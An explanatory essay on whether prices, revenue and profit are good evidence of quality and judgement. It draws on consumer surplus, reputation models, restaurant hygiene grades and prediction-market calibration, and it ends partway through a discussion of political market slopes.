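# Market prices and revenue as measures of good judgement and quality

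## What do price, revenue, quality and good judgement mean?

People often use market results to judge work and the people who do it. A student buys the bestselling textbook, assuming it is the best, and newspapers ask billionaires for their views on subjects that have little to do with the business that made them rich. This is partly reasonable, because buyers spending their own money have a reason to choose carefully, and a seller whose work is poor may lose customers to a rival. But buyers can be mistaken, a cheap product can be worth a great deal to the people who use it, and a trader can get rich through luck. The same problem now arises with work that AI systems produce, since approval, sales and usage are often the only measures available.

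Economists have worked on parts of this problem since at least the 1840s. Their answers depend on the meanings of a few words that people use loosely in everyday speech.

### The terms

*Price* is what a buyer pays for one unit of something. The buyers and sellers at the margin set it; these are the ones who would drop out if it moved slightly against them. *Revenue* is the price times the number of units sold. *Profit* is revenue minus costs or, for a trader, gains minus losses. A firm can have very large revenue and no profit if it spends everything it takes in on making and advertising its product.

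*Willingness to pay* is the most a buyer would give for something rather than go without it. It depends on the buyer's need, wealth and beliefs about the product. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall observed that a pound's worth of satisfaction is much greater for an ordinary poor man than for an ordinary rich one. He thought this mattered little when comparing goods that all classes buy, such as tea and salt, but that correcting for it would change "the whole character of the estimate" when comparing either of them with champagne or pineapples.

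*Consumer surplus* is what a good is worth to its buyers minus what they pay for it. Marshall defined it as the price a buyer would be willing to pay minus the price he does pay. The two definitions differ only when the buyer is wrong about what he is getting. Anderson and Engers's *Consumer Surplus* summarises a known weakness of both versions, which is that they count a dollar of surplus the same whoever receives it. Critics say that this gives too much weight to the preferences of the wealthy. Defenders answer that consumer surplus measures efficiency and that redistribution is a separate question.

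*Quality* is how well a piece of work serves its purpose, as assessed by a hypothetical competent judge with time and full information. This judge need not be anyone actually in the market. A tax return is good if it is correct and claims everything the client is entitled to, whether or not the client notices. *Good judgement* means forming accurate beliefs from the available information and choosing well based on them, regardless of whether the outcome is lucky. Someone who turns down a bet at terrible odds has judged well even if the bet would have won.

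A *proxy* is something measurable used in place of what one cares about, as exam marks are used in place of learning. Price, revenue and profit are proxies when people use them to assess quality or judgement. An imperfect proxy can still be useful, but under Goodhart's law it tends to stop being a good measure of the goal once people target the proxy itself.

### Two products

In a hypothetical example, two products each have 1,000 buyers, and each buyer takes one unit. Every buyer of Product A knows that it is worth 100 to them, but several firms can make it, and competition holds the price at 10. The buyers of Product B expect it to be worth 60 to them, pay 50, and then find that it is worth 20.

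| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Value each buyer expects | 100 | 60 |
| Price | 10 | 50 |
| Value each buyer gets | 100 | 20 |
| Revenue | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Consumer surplus | 90,000 | −30,000 |

Product B is five times as successful as Product A when measured by revenue, but each of its buyers is 30 worse off than if they had kept their money.

Product A has low revenue because its sellers keep only a small part of the value they create. Suppose one firm obtained a patent on it and raised the price to 90. All 1,000 people would still buy, revenue would rise to 90,000, and consumer surplus would fall to 10,000. The product would be as good as before, and its total worth to buyers would still be 100,000. Revenue would rise ninefold only because the seller kept more of that value.

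Product B has high revenue because its buyers overestimate its value. If they knew the true value, none of them would pay more than 20, and revenue could not exceed 20,000. But each expects to gain 10 when they buy, so a survey at the till would find satisfied customers. *Asymmetric Information*, a textbook chapter, describes a similar case with bottles of 1% DEET, an insect repellent assumed in the example to be too weak for insects to notice. Buyers believe they are gaining a surplus, but they are wasting their money. The sellers gain nothing either, because competition eliminates their potential profits. High revenue from a bad product therefore does not show that anyone gained from it.

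The invented numbers for A and B show only that revenue and benefit can diverge in either direction. Determining how often this happens in real markets requires evidence.

### Why the price reflects the last unit

Product A may look odd, since one might expect people to pay more for what they value more. In the traditional version of this puzzle, water costs almost nothing though nobody can live without it, while diamonds are expensive but mostly ornamental. Classical economists separated value in use from value in exchange, which names the gap but doesn't explain it. Ekelund and Hébert, in *Consumer surplus*, credit the French engineer Jules Dupuit with a better theory, which he set out in a series of papers between 1844 and 1853. He argued that price depends on both scarcity and marginal utility, the benefit from one more unit.

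Dupuit's example was a city with ample water from a stream that flows through it. Its residents would suffer terribly without water, but one more bucket is worth next to nothing to them because the stream is full and close by. Diamonds are scarce enough that an additional one still goes to somebody who wants it badly and can pay. William Stanley Jevons, an English economist, arrived at the same principle in 1860. The encyclopedia entry *Jevons, William Stanley* quotes a letter in which he told his brother that the benefit a man gets from the last portion of plain food decreases as the amount he has increases.

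Marshall put figures on the idea. His imaginary tea drinker would buy one pound of tea a year at a price of 20 shillings, and a second pound only if the price fell to 14. He would add a third at 10 shillings, a fourth at 6, a fifth at 4, a sixth at 3 and a seventh at 2. The actual price is 2 shillings, so he buys seven pounds and spends 14 shillings. To him those seven pounds are worth at least

20 + 14 + 10 + 6 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 59 shillings,

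which leaves a consumer surplus of at least 45. The price of 2 shillings matches only the worth of the seventh pound. Anyone who took the man's spending as the measure of what tea does for him would be too low by a factor of more than four.

The same reasoning explains why people spend more on tea than on salt although they would miss salt more. Marshall imagined shipwrecked men who had a few pounds of each to share and expected to wait a year for rescue. They would value the salt more. In ordinary life salt is so cheap that everyone already has as much as they want, so another pound would bring little satisfaction. Marshall also admitted that nobody can accurately guess how much people would buy at prices far from the ones they are used to, so estimates of a good's total worth could be very wrong. He thought this was especially true of necessities, which means consumer surplus is hardest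 to measure for some of the goods where it is largest.

### What buyers can find out

Unlike Marshall's tea drinker, who knows what tea does for him, the buyers of Product B don't know what it does for them. How long their mistake can last depends on the kind of product. Phillip Nelson drew the basic distinction in 1970, and *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restated it with examples. A *search good* is one that buyers can judge by inspecting it before they pay, as with the style of a dress. An *experience good* is one that they can judge only by using it, as with the taste of canned tuna. Strictly speaking, Nelson applied the terms to qualities rather than to whole products, and many products have both kinds. Buyers can see the style of a dress in the shop, for example, but not how well it washes.

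The distinction matters because buyers have different powers over the seller in each case. With a search good, the seller gains little by exaggerating, since the buyer will see the truth before paying. Nelson allowed two exceptions. A seller can exaggerate by up to the cost of the buyer's wasted trip. When an advertisement cannot convey a real attraction, such as the charm of an apartment, the seller may also gain by exaggerating another feature that is easier to describe. With an experience good, the buyer's main power is to refuse to buy again. If Product B is an experience good, it might bring in 50,000 in its first year and close to nothing afterwards.

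Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a third class, the *credence good*, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is the usual example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe a broken-down car that needs only an adjustment to the motor. If the garage replaces the entire engine instead, the car runs again, and the driver does not notice any difference from the repair he needed. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, say more generally that the customer can usually tell afterwards whether the service was enough to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary.

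If Product B is a credence good, its buyers may go on believing that they received a value of 60, and so buy it again and recommend it to their friends. This makes repeat purchases much weaker evidence of quality for engine repairs than for tuna, where they are decent evidence.

### Four claims that people run together

When someone points to money as proof of worth, the argument usually contains one or more of these claims:

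1. A price sums up what people know.
2. A dearer or better-selling product is better.
3. A seller's revenue measures the good done.
4. A person's profit measures that person's judgement.

They are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument that prices sum up knowledge. If someone finds a valuable new use for tin, its price will rise, and people will use less of it without knowing why the price rose. The higher price reflects how scarce tin is relative to its uses, and gives no reason to think that the tin has become purer. The natural way to test whether prices sum up knowledge is to compare them with facts that come to light later, for instance by checking whether events that a betting market put at 70% happened about 70% of the time.

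Showing that more expensive or better-selling products are better requires a measure of quality that does not itself come from the market. Nelson offered a theoretical argument for a version of the claim, that big, heavily advertised brands should tend to be the better buys. He reasoned that firms that can produce what buyers want more cheaply than others will find it profitable to expand, both by advertising more and by giving buyers more for their money. In three issues of *Life* magazine from March 1972, he found six brands that advertised themselves as the largest in their class and none that advertised a lower rank. This suggests that sellers expect buyers to take size as a good sign, but it does not show that buyers are right to do so. Nelson's argument also assumes for simplicity that all consumers have the same income and tastes. And a better buy is not always a better product, since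 it may just be cheap. Direct tests have found a modest relation between price and tested quality. A report from NIST, the US standards institute, gives average rank correlations of 0.36 for 1960–67 and 0.27 for 1970–77, where 1 would mean that the more expensive product always did better and 0 that there was no relation.

Testing the claim about revenue requires knowing what the product was worth to its buyers and any effects on people outside the sale. Neither appears in a company's accounts. Testing the claim about profit requires knowing what the person knew when he made his decisions, or having a record long enough to separate skill from luck.

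Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. The price of Product A may reflect everything anyone knows about the cost of making it, while the sellers' revenue is only a tenth of what the product is worth to its buyers. An investor might buy shares in the maker of Product B before its sales rise sharply and sell them before customers discover the product's flaws. Her profit may well reflect excellent judgement about how customers behave, but it is not evidence that the product is good.

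### Value and merit

Hayek, one of the best-known defenders of the price system, denied that a person's income shows their merit. In the chapter *Equality, Value, and Merit* of *The Constitution of Liberty*, he distinguished the value of a service to the people who receive it from the merit of the person who provides it. By merit he meant whatever makes conduct deserve praise, which he thought depended on effort rather than results. A fine voice is valuable to listeners whether or not the singer worked for it. Someone can fail completely despite great merit, or succeed fully by accident. Hayek mentions a pianist who reportedly said he would perform even if he had to pay to do it. If so, we can't infer from his fee how much he sacrificed to perform.

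Hayek argued that an observer would need to know everything a person knew when acting, as well as that person's skill, confidence and state of mind, to judge their merit properly. Observers rarely know this much. He saw this ignorance as the main reason to let people decide for themselves, and he concluded that pay should follow value rather than merit. In research or speculation, where nobody can tell beforehand who will succeed, the winners have to receive the gain even though many others may have made efforts of equal merit. He also suggested that a society in which everyone took a high income as proof of merit would probably be much more unbearable for the unsuccessful than one that admitted income and merit were only loosely connected.

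Merit in this sense is different from good judgement, because a hard-working person can still judge badly. But Hayek's obstacle applies to both, because both depend on what the person knew at the time, which a profit figure does not include.

Hayek was more confident that prices reflect value. He wrote that a service will generally earn in the market what it is worth to those who benefit from it, and that the value of a result is the only thing outsiders can judge with any confidence. Product A is a difficult case for this view because its makers receive 10 for something worth 100. A defender could reply that Hayek meant the value of one more unit, which is what a producer needs to know when deciding whether to make more. The needless engine replacement is harder to reconcile with his view, because even the customer cannot judge the value of the result.

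## Why would markets reward solving problems people care about?

People who treat sales as evidence of good work usually rely on an argument about buyers, whether or not they spell it out:

1. Buyers spend their own money, so they have a reason to choose carefully.
2. They know their own problem better than anyone else does.
3. They can tell whether a purchase solved it.
4. If it didn't, they can go elsewhere.

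If all four premises hold, a seller who solves nobody's problem will run out of customers, so lasting revenue must go to sellers who do solve problems. The premises allow for mistakes, so a seller can still earn revenue for a while without solving a problem. Product B took 50,000 from people who had not yet used it, and the premises imply only that those people won't come back.

The argument gives a reason to think that a seller with lasting revenue does something useful, but not that everyone who does something useful gets paid for it. Graham's essay *How to Make Wealth* (2004) gives the example of penicillin. He writes that it has made everyone richer, since people are less likely to die of infections, but that scientists of that period effectively gave away the wealth they created.

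### Where the argument comes from

Adam Smith made a version of this argument in 1776 against the guilds, which limited who could practise a trade and demanded long apprenticeships. He denied that this protected the public from bad work. He thought the fear of losing customers keeps a workman honest, and that a guild weakens this fear because people have to employ its members however badly they behave. He claimed that in many guild towns, anyone who wanted a job done tolerably had to go to the suburbs, where workmen had no guild privileges and depended on their reputation. But he thought buyers still needed some help, and that the sterling mark on silver and the stamps on linen gave them much better security than any apprenticeship rule.

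The premise that buyers know their own problem comes mostly from Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, he pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics can't capture this knowledge because they leave out small differences that matter to the person on the spot. What people want is also partly private, and Hayek wrote of using resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". An outside expert choosing a car for a family would have to ask how often the grandparents come along and how much the family minds a noisy engine.

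The Austrian economist Mises (1951), in *Profit and Loss*, described buying as a "daily repeated plebiscite" in which consumers elect the people who run businesses. Each purchase adds only a little to a seller's position, so reaching the top takes many purchases over a long time, but a seller who disappoints buyers can lose the position quickly. Mises also explained why sellers would look for unsolved problems. Profit appears when production does not match what buyers want, and it goes to whoever notices the mismatch first. Once rivals catch up, the cost of materials and labour rises to meet the price of the product, and the profit disappears. He distinguished profit in this sense from monopoly gains, interest on capital and the owner's pay for his own work, although the same owner may receive all of them.

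Graham, a programmer who sold his company Viaweb to Yahoo, turned the argument into practical advice. He defined wealth as the things people want and money as a way of moving it around, and he told founders to test their work by the number of users. He thought this was a better guide than a founder's own idea of which problems matter, however good the founder is technically. He had met a woman who was starting an "outdoor portal" because she liked the outdoors. He suggested that someone like her start a business recovering data from crashed hard disks, a service people badly need.

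*Core Concept Conversation*, a forum post about the essay, points out a tension between its two definitions of wealth. The main text defines wealth as what people want, while a footnote defines it as what people will give you money for. The second definition is the useful one for a founder who needs an income, but anyone judging quality has to keep the two separate. People want penicillin whether or not they pay its discoverer, and the buyers of Product B pay for something they would not want if they understood it. Graham himself listed ways to get money without creating wealth, including inheritance, fraud, monopoly and lobbying, and he suspected that most of the greatest fortunes involved several of them.

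### Buyers compared with committees, prizes and popularity

Defenders of markets can admit that buyers make many mistakes and still claim that other ways of judging work are often worse. A committee that picks software for an office may never have to use it, and its members lose little if it is bad. The same is true of a jury awarding a prize. Popularity takes even less commitment, since anyone can praise a book without opening it. But a buyer who pays 50 for a product worth only 20 to him loses 30 of his own money, which gives him a reason to be more careful next time.

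Hayek accepted that a group of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, but added that this only moves the difficulty to choosing the experts. This is a good argument against committees, but buyers face the same difficulty whenever they hire a doctor or a lawyer.

Mises explained why people might choose well as shoppers and badly elsewhere. Voters have to choose between policies whose effects come much later, and most cannot follow the long chains of reasoning involved, whereas shoppers choose between things that satisfy a want at once. He also doubted the public's ability to recognise great artists and thinkers, and called how poets laureate are chosen "certainly questionable". But he thought it impermissible to question the market's choice of entrepreneurs, because only the consumer can say what satisfies him.

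This distinction applies to fewer purchases than Mises wanted. It fits nylon stockings, one of his examples, but not a pension plan, a course of medical treatment or a structural survey of a house. Buyers of these are in much the same position as his voter, choosing between means whose effects will appear years later, if they can see the effects at all. The distinction is therefore a reason to trust buyers about some purchases and to distrust them about others.

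Mises also challenged critics who claim to know better than the people running businesses to earn the profit themselves. This challenge works well against someone who says that shops lack a product that would be popular, but less well against someone who says that a product on sale is bad. A critic who discovers that Product B is worth only 20 cannot earn anything from this knowledge unless she convinces buyers who believe it is worth 60, which may be harder than making the discovery.

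One clear advantage of committees is that they can spread the cost of testing a product. Suppose a proper test of Product B costs 1,000. No single buyer would pay that to avoid losing 30, but the 1,000 buyers together lose 30,000. If a committee tested the product once, published the result and split the cost among the buyers, each would pay 1 and save 29 overall. Buyers who pay for their own mistakes have a reason to judge well, but they may lack the time, skill or equipment to do so.

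### When does reputation keep a seller honest?

The fourth premise is that disappointed buyers leave. It is less obvious that the threat of leaving makes sellers do good work. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when it does. They assumed that courts do not enforce promises about quality and that sellers care only about money. In their model, buyers cannot tell before paying whether a product is better than some minimum standard. But if a seller cheats even one buyer, all the others know by the next period and never buy from that seller again.

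Even under these conditions, which strongly favour buyers, the threat of losing future sales can fail. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of good work, an honest seller earns nothing extra from future sales and so loses nothing by forfeiting them, while cheating brings a quick gain. Every seller therefore cheats, and buyers, expecting this, refuse to pay for more than the minimum standard. Sellers do good work only if the price is far enough above its cost that losing future sales would outweigh the gain from cheating.

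A simplified version of their model, with an added chance that bad work goes unnoticed, shows how much higher. It has five quantities:

- *p* is the price of one job, with one job per period.
- *H* is the cost of doing the job well.
- *L* is the lower cost of doing it badly.
- *r* is the discount rate per period, which measures how much less the seller values money that comes later.
- *q* is the chance in each period that buyers discover the bad work and all leave for good.

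An honest seller earns *p* − *H* in every period. Discounted at *r*, that endless stream is worth (*p* − *H*)/*r* today. A cheat earns more per period, *p* − *L*, but the stream may stop after any period with probability *q*. The risk of losing everything works like an addition to the discount rate, so the stream is worth (*p* − *L*)/(*r* + *q*). Honesty pays if

(*p* − *H*)/*r* ≥ (*p* − *L*)/(*r* + *q*).

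Suppose a seller charges 120 for work that costs 100 to do well and 60 to do badly, and the discount rate is 0.1. Good work earns 20 per period, which is worth 20/0.1 = 200 in total. Bad work earns 60 per period until buyers discover it. If they have a 50% chance of discovering it in each period, bad work is worth 60/(0.1 + 0.5) = 100, and the seller does better by staying honest. If the chance is only 10%, bad work is worth 60/(0.1 + 0.1) = 300. Cheating is more profitable than honesty whenever the chance is below 20%.

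Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest price at which honesty pays, which is *H* + *r*(*H* − *L*)/*q*. With the same costs and discount rate, it rises steeply as discovery becomes less likely:

| Chance of discovery per period | Lowest price at which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 104 |
| 50% | 108 |
| 20% | 120 |
| 5% | 180 |
| 1% | 500 |

The 100% row corresponds to the case Klein and Leffler analysed, in which news of cheating always spreads. They noted that the premium has to be larger when buyers talk to each other less, when they forget, or when new buyers who haven't heard the news keep arriving. In their full model, a cheat can also expand production because bad work is cheap to make, which raises the necessary price further. When discovery is very unlikely, buyers may reasonably decide that good work isn't worth the price needed to keep the seller honest.

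Sellers also have less reason to be honest when customers buy less often. A discount rate of 0.1 is plausible if a period is a year. If people buy the product only once every ten years, the same yearly rate compounds to about 1.6 per period, and with a 20% chance of discovery the lowest honest price rises from 120 to about 419. A lunch counter therefore has a much stronger reason to protect its reputation than a company that replaces roofs, unless the roofer's customers talk to each other.

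The threat of losing future sales also deters cheating only if everyone is uncertain about when the seller will stop trading. If buyers and seller both know which period is the last, the seller will cheat in it, because there are no later sales to lose. Buyers will then pay only for minimum quality in that period, so the seller has no reason to avoid cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A seller who cheats must also be unable to return under a new name, which Klein and Leffler assumed. Where buyers can't tell which firm made what they bought, poor work damages the whole trade's reputation, and the firm responsible bears only a small part of the loss.

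### What the price premium says about quality

The idea that people pay extra for trust is old. Klein and Leffler quote Adam Smith's remark that goldsmiths and jewellers earn more than other workmen of equal or greater skill because customers trust them with precious metals. In their own model, buyers have reason to treat a high price as a sign of good work even if they can't judge the work themselves, as long as they know the seller has valuable future sales to lose.

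But the buyer does need to know the seller's costs. A price of 120 protects the buyer if good work costs 100. If the firm is so inefficient that good work costs it 118, the premium is only 2, and the firm is again tempted to cheat. Klein and Leffler thought this explains some advertising that seems to carry no information, such as celebrity endorsements and sponsorship of sports events. A firm that has visibly spent heavily on its name can recover the money only through years of sales at a good margin, so buyers can infer that the margin exists. Shops fit expensive carpets for the same reason. Rival firms attracted by the premium compete through this kind of spending, since a lower price would make buyers suspect bad work. In the end, the premium gives each firm only a normal return on what it has spent.

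Nelson had argued that firms offering the best buys gain most from advertising. Klein and Leffler thought this circular, because heavy advertising pays off for the best firms only if buyers already take it as a sign of a good buy, and buyers have reason to do so only if the best firms already advertise most. They also cited work by Schmalensee showing that under Nelson's assumptions the heaviest advertisers could be fly-by-night firms selling the worst goods. Klein and Leffler's alternative is more convincing in theory, but they offered little evidence for it. They noted that unbranded products had 7% of the market for ordinary aspirin and only 1% for children's aspirin. This suggests that people pay for reassurance when more is at stake, but it doesn't show that the branded aspirin was better. Sellers can also fake the signal. Klein and Leffler give the example of a firm that buys a cheap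 local slot during a national television show and then boasts of having appeared on it.

They thought other protections were sometimes better than reputation. When an outsider such as a judge can measure quality inexpensively, a contract or warranty may protect buyers at lower cost. Minimum standards set by government can help when contracts are expensive to enforce and cheating is very profitable, although they harm people who would have preferred a cheaper, lower-quality product.

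### What happened when restaurants had to show their hygiene grades

If the argument is right, giving buyers better information should make good work more profitable, and sellers should respond by improving. A restaurant hygiene rule in Los Angeles County provided a test. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to have restaurants display their inspection results, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. After each inspection the restaurant received a card showing an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, or the score itself if it was below 70.

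*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined inspection records from 1996 to 1998 with tax data on the quarterly revenue of 13,544 restaurants. Inspectors arrived at random times, so some restaurants had cards months before others, and cities within the county made display compulsory on different dates. Jin and Leslie could therefore compare restaurants with and without cards in the same quarter.

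Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a change in a restaurant's hygiene made no detectable difference to its revenue. With compulsory cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A, which is nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by about 0.7% at those with a B and fell by 1% at those with a C. Customers had presumably always disliked dirty kitchens, but without the cards they could not tell which ones were dirty.

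Inspection scores also rose, by an estimated 4.4 points under compulsory display, but this result is less secure than the one about revenue. Every restaurant inspected after the rule took effect got a card, so the researchers had no group of inspections without cards to compare with. The county also changed its scoring method twice during the period, and the first change alone added about 8 points, which the researchers had to separate from the effect of the cards. Inspectors may also have become more generous once low scores drove customers away. To check this, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness and estimated that the cards reduced them by 20%. Other researchers have since re-examined the study, and this figure is best treated as one team's estimate.

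Reputation was of some use even before the cards. According to an article in the magazine Choices, the same two researchers found in 2005 that chain restaurants already had better hygiene on average than independent ones. Diners who have eaten at one branch know something about the others, so a chain has more sales to lose from poor hygiene. But branches run by franchisees tended to be dirtier than those the company owned. This fits a problem Klein and Leffler described, in which an independent retailer sells under a brand it doesn't own and so bears only part of the damage when it cheats.

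In theory, restaurants should not have to be forced to post their grades. The cleanest would post theirs to attract customers, diners would become suspicious of those that didn't, and the next cleanest would then post too, until only the worst had no reason to. In Los Angeles, scores rose by almost as much where display was voluntary as where it was compulsory, but Jin and Leslie warned that the restaurants in the voluntary areas may have been preparing for a compulsory rule. Maricopa County in Arizona adopted voluntary grading in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58% of the inspections that followed led to a posted grade. Among A restaurants, the better ones were less likely to post than the weaker ones, so diners who took a missing grade as a bad sign would sometimes have avoided the cleanest kitchens. The researchers' best explanation is that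 some very good restaurants don't post their grades because they want to suggest they have nothing to prove.

Buyers also respond to the label more than to what it measures. New York City introduced its own compulsory grade cards in 2010, and Kang's *Effect of Information on Consumer Perception* found that an A was more strongly associated with diners' ratings than the underlying inspection score was. The association extended to ratings of food and decor. This is only a correlation, and well-run restaurants may be better at everything, but it suggests that a restaurant just above the line for an A could gain much more than its inspection score justifies.

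Information does not always improve quality either. Jin and Leslie cite a 1998 study by Chipty and Witte of agencies that gave parents free information about the quality and prices of child care. Having an agency made no difference to the quality of care on offer. The Los Angeles cards were unusual because they were compulsory, had a standard format and were visible from the pavement when diners were choosing where to eat. They also depended on trained inspectors, paid by the county, who checked things diners never see. The market rewarded clean kitchens only after experts had judged them, much as Smith's buyers of silver relied on the sterling mark.

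### The conditions the argument needs

Even in the best case, revenue leaves out harm to people outside the sale and gives more weight to buyers with more to spend. Within those limits, lasting revenue is good evidence that a seller solves buyers' problems when:

- The people who pay are the ones who have the problem, and they lose their own money if they choose badly.
- They understand the problem well enough to know what would count as solving it.
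- They can see whether the work was good, or can rely on someone who has checked, and they find out soon enough to act on it.
- They can move to another seller without much trouble or expense.
- News of bad work reaches other buyers and stays attached to the seller who did it.
- The seller expects to go on trading, and earns enough from honest work that losing its customers would cost more than cheating would gain.

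## How accurate are market prices as forecasts?

Prediction markets offer a good test of the claim that prices sum up what people know. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. They stake their own money, and they all learn who was right once the event is over. Patients and car owners may never learn whether they judged correctly. Researchers can compare thousands of prices with the outcomes. If prices are poor forecasts under these conditions, there is little reason to trust them elsewhere. But good forecasts here would not show that the price of a medical treatment reflects as much knowledge.

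### How trading puts information into a price

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins trades at 60 cents, and a trader has seen private polling that puts the chance at 75%. By that estimate, each contract is worth 75 cents on average, so she buys. Once nobody will sell at 60 cents, she has to offer more, which raises the price. Another trader, who knows that a scandal is about to break, sells and pushes the price back down. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, give this as the classic explanation of why such markets forecast well. They add that attempts to manipulate the price usually fail because other traders can profit by trading against a false price.

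The efficient-market hypothesis is the strongest form of this reasoning. In Eugene Fama's 1970 version, quoted in Bai, Philippon and Savov's *Have Financial Markets Become More Informative?* (2013), prices at any time "fully reflect" all available information. If so, nobody can expect to make an unusual profit from something already known, because the price will already have moved. Such a price can still be far from the outcome. A contract that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads should trade at 50 cents, which will always be 50 cents away from the final payout of $1 or nothing.

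Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that prices cannot fully reflect all available information if information costs money. Suppose it costs $1,000 to find out whether a mining company has struck gold. If the share price immediately revealed whatever a researcher learned, she would have to buy at the full price and would lose her $1,000, while everyone else would get the information free. Nobody would pay for research, so the price would contain none, and a single person who did pay could make a large profit. This paradox is resolved because prices reveal only part of what informed traders know, since prices also move for unrelated reasons, such as someone selling shares to buy a house. Informed traders earn just enough from what remains hidden to cover the cost of their research.

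On this theory, prices should contain more information as research gets cheaper. Bai and colleagues tested this on large US companies from 1960 to 2014 by measuring how well differences in share prices predicted differences in later earnings. Between 1960 and 2010, their measure rose by more than 50% for earnings three and five years ahead, but barely changed for earnings one year ahead. For companies outside the S&P 500 index it appeared to fall, which they attributed to a change in the kind of company listed. They pointed out that a price can predict earnings well merely because managers have told investors what they expect, in which case managers learn nothing new from it. Several indirect tests suggested that investors had also produced more information of their own.

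Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) distinguishes prices you cannot beat from institutions that work well. If houses in a city are overpriced, the price stays wrong because it is hard to bet against a house, so people who know about the error cannot profit from it. Yudkowsky describes a similar failure in American hospitals, which kept giving some sick infants an intravenous formula that damaged their livers, although doctors had evidence for a better one, and nobody could get rich by noticing the mistake. Difficulty in profiting from a system's mistakes is therefore weak evidence that it makes few of them, unless people who spot a mistake can profit by correcting it.

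### What a price of 70 cents says about traders' beliefs

A price of 0.70 need not equal the traders' average estimate of the probability. The economist Charles Manski showed this in 2006 with a model that Bürgi, Deng and Whelan summarise in *Makers and Takers* (2026). His traders have equal budgets and are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their expected winnings, so each stakes everything on whichever side looks underpriced.

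Suppose there are 100 traders with $21 each. Those who think the chance is above 70% buy Yes contracts at 70 cents and get 30 each. Those who think it is lower buy No contracts at 30 cents and get 70 each. Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract, because the two stakes together make up the $1 that goes to the winner. If *n* traders buy Yes, then

30*n* = 70(100 − *n*), so *n* = 70.

The same calculation works at any price *p*. If a share *s* of traders buys Yes, the two sides match when *s*/*p* = (1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*), which gives *s* = *p*. So at a price of 0.70, 70% of traders put the probability of Yes above 0.70 and 30% put it below.

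It does not tell us how far above or below. The average belief is lowest if the 70 optimists are only just above 0.70 and the 30 pessimists think the event impossible. It is highest if the optimists are certain and the pessimists are only just below 0.70:

- Lowest: 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.49
- Highest: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.91

In general, the average lies between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². This range is widest at a price of 0.50, where it runs from 0.25 to 0.75. At a price of 0.95, it narrows to about 0.90 to 1.00.

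Most people don't bet everything they have on a small difference of opinion, and more cautious traders bring the price closer to the average belief. Bürgi and colleagues cite later work in which the price equals the average belief if traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth and their beliefs are spread symmetrically. This result doesn't hold for the other utility functions in the same standard family. Traders also have unequal budgets. According to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, a single trader at one point held more than 20% of the Yes shares on a Trump victory in 2024 on Polymarket, a large cryptocurrency-based exchange.

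None of this shows that prices forecast badly, because the average trader may be wrong, and a price that differs from the average trader's belief may be closer to the truth. Measuring how well prices forecast requires comparing them with outcomes.

### Do events priced at 70% happen 70% of the time?

One large recent test of calibration is Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, which covers 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange. Le estimated a slope for each subject and each length of time before the contract closed. A slope of 1 means that prices need no stretching or shrinking to match how often events happened. Above 1, prices sit too close to 50%, so favourites are too cheap and outsiders too dear. Below 1, prices are too extreme. These are some of the slopes for Kalshi:

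| Subject | Last hour | 1–2 days before | 2–7 days before | Over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sport | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

Raising a price's odds to the power of the slope gives the odds for a corrected probability. (Le's full formula also corrects for a general tilt towards Yes or No.) A price of 70 cents, for example, means odds of 7 to 3. For a political contract a few days from closing, the slope of 1.83 gives a corrected probability of about 83%. For a weather contract in its last hour, the slope of 0.69 gives about 64%. Le suggests that weather traders overreact to the latest forecasts and that strong convictions on both sides keep political prices near the middle,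 but his data cannot confirm either explanation.

Delay may explain some of the compression at long horizons. If an outsider trades at 5 cents but has a 2% chance of winning, a trader can expect to profit by buying No for 95 cents. But if she must wait a year for the payout, she may earn more by putting the money in a bank, which would leave the outsider's price too high.

The political slopes are less certain than the number of trades suggests, because thousands of trades may depend on one result. Kalshi's political markets covered only about 850 separate events. After allowing for this kind of dependence between trades, Le found that roughly half the variation in slopes across all subjects, horizons and trade sizes was statistical noise. Political prices were still too close to 50%, and the same pattern appeared on Polymarket. Larger stakes did not correct this. On Kalshi, political trades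 of more than 100 contracts had a slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for trades of a single contract, though on Polymarket the difference was too uncertain to rely on.

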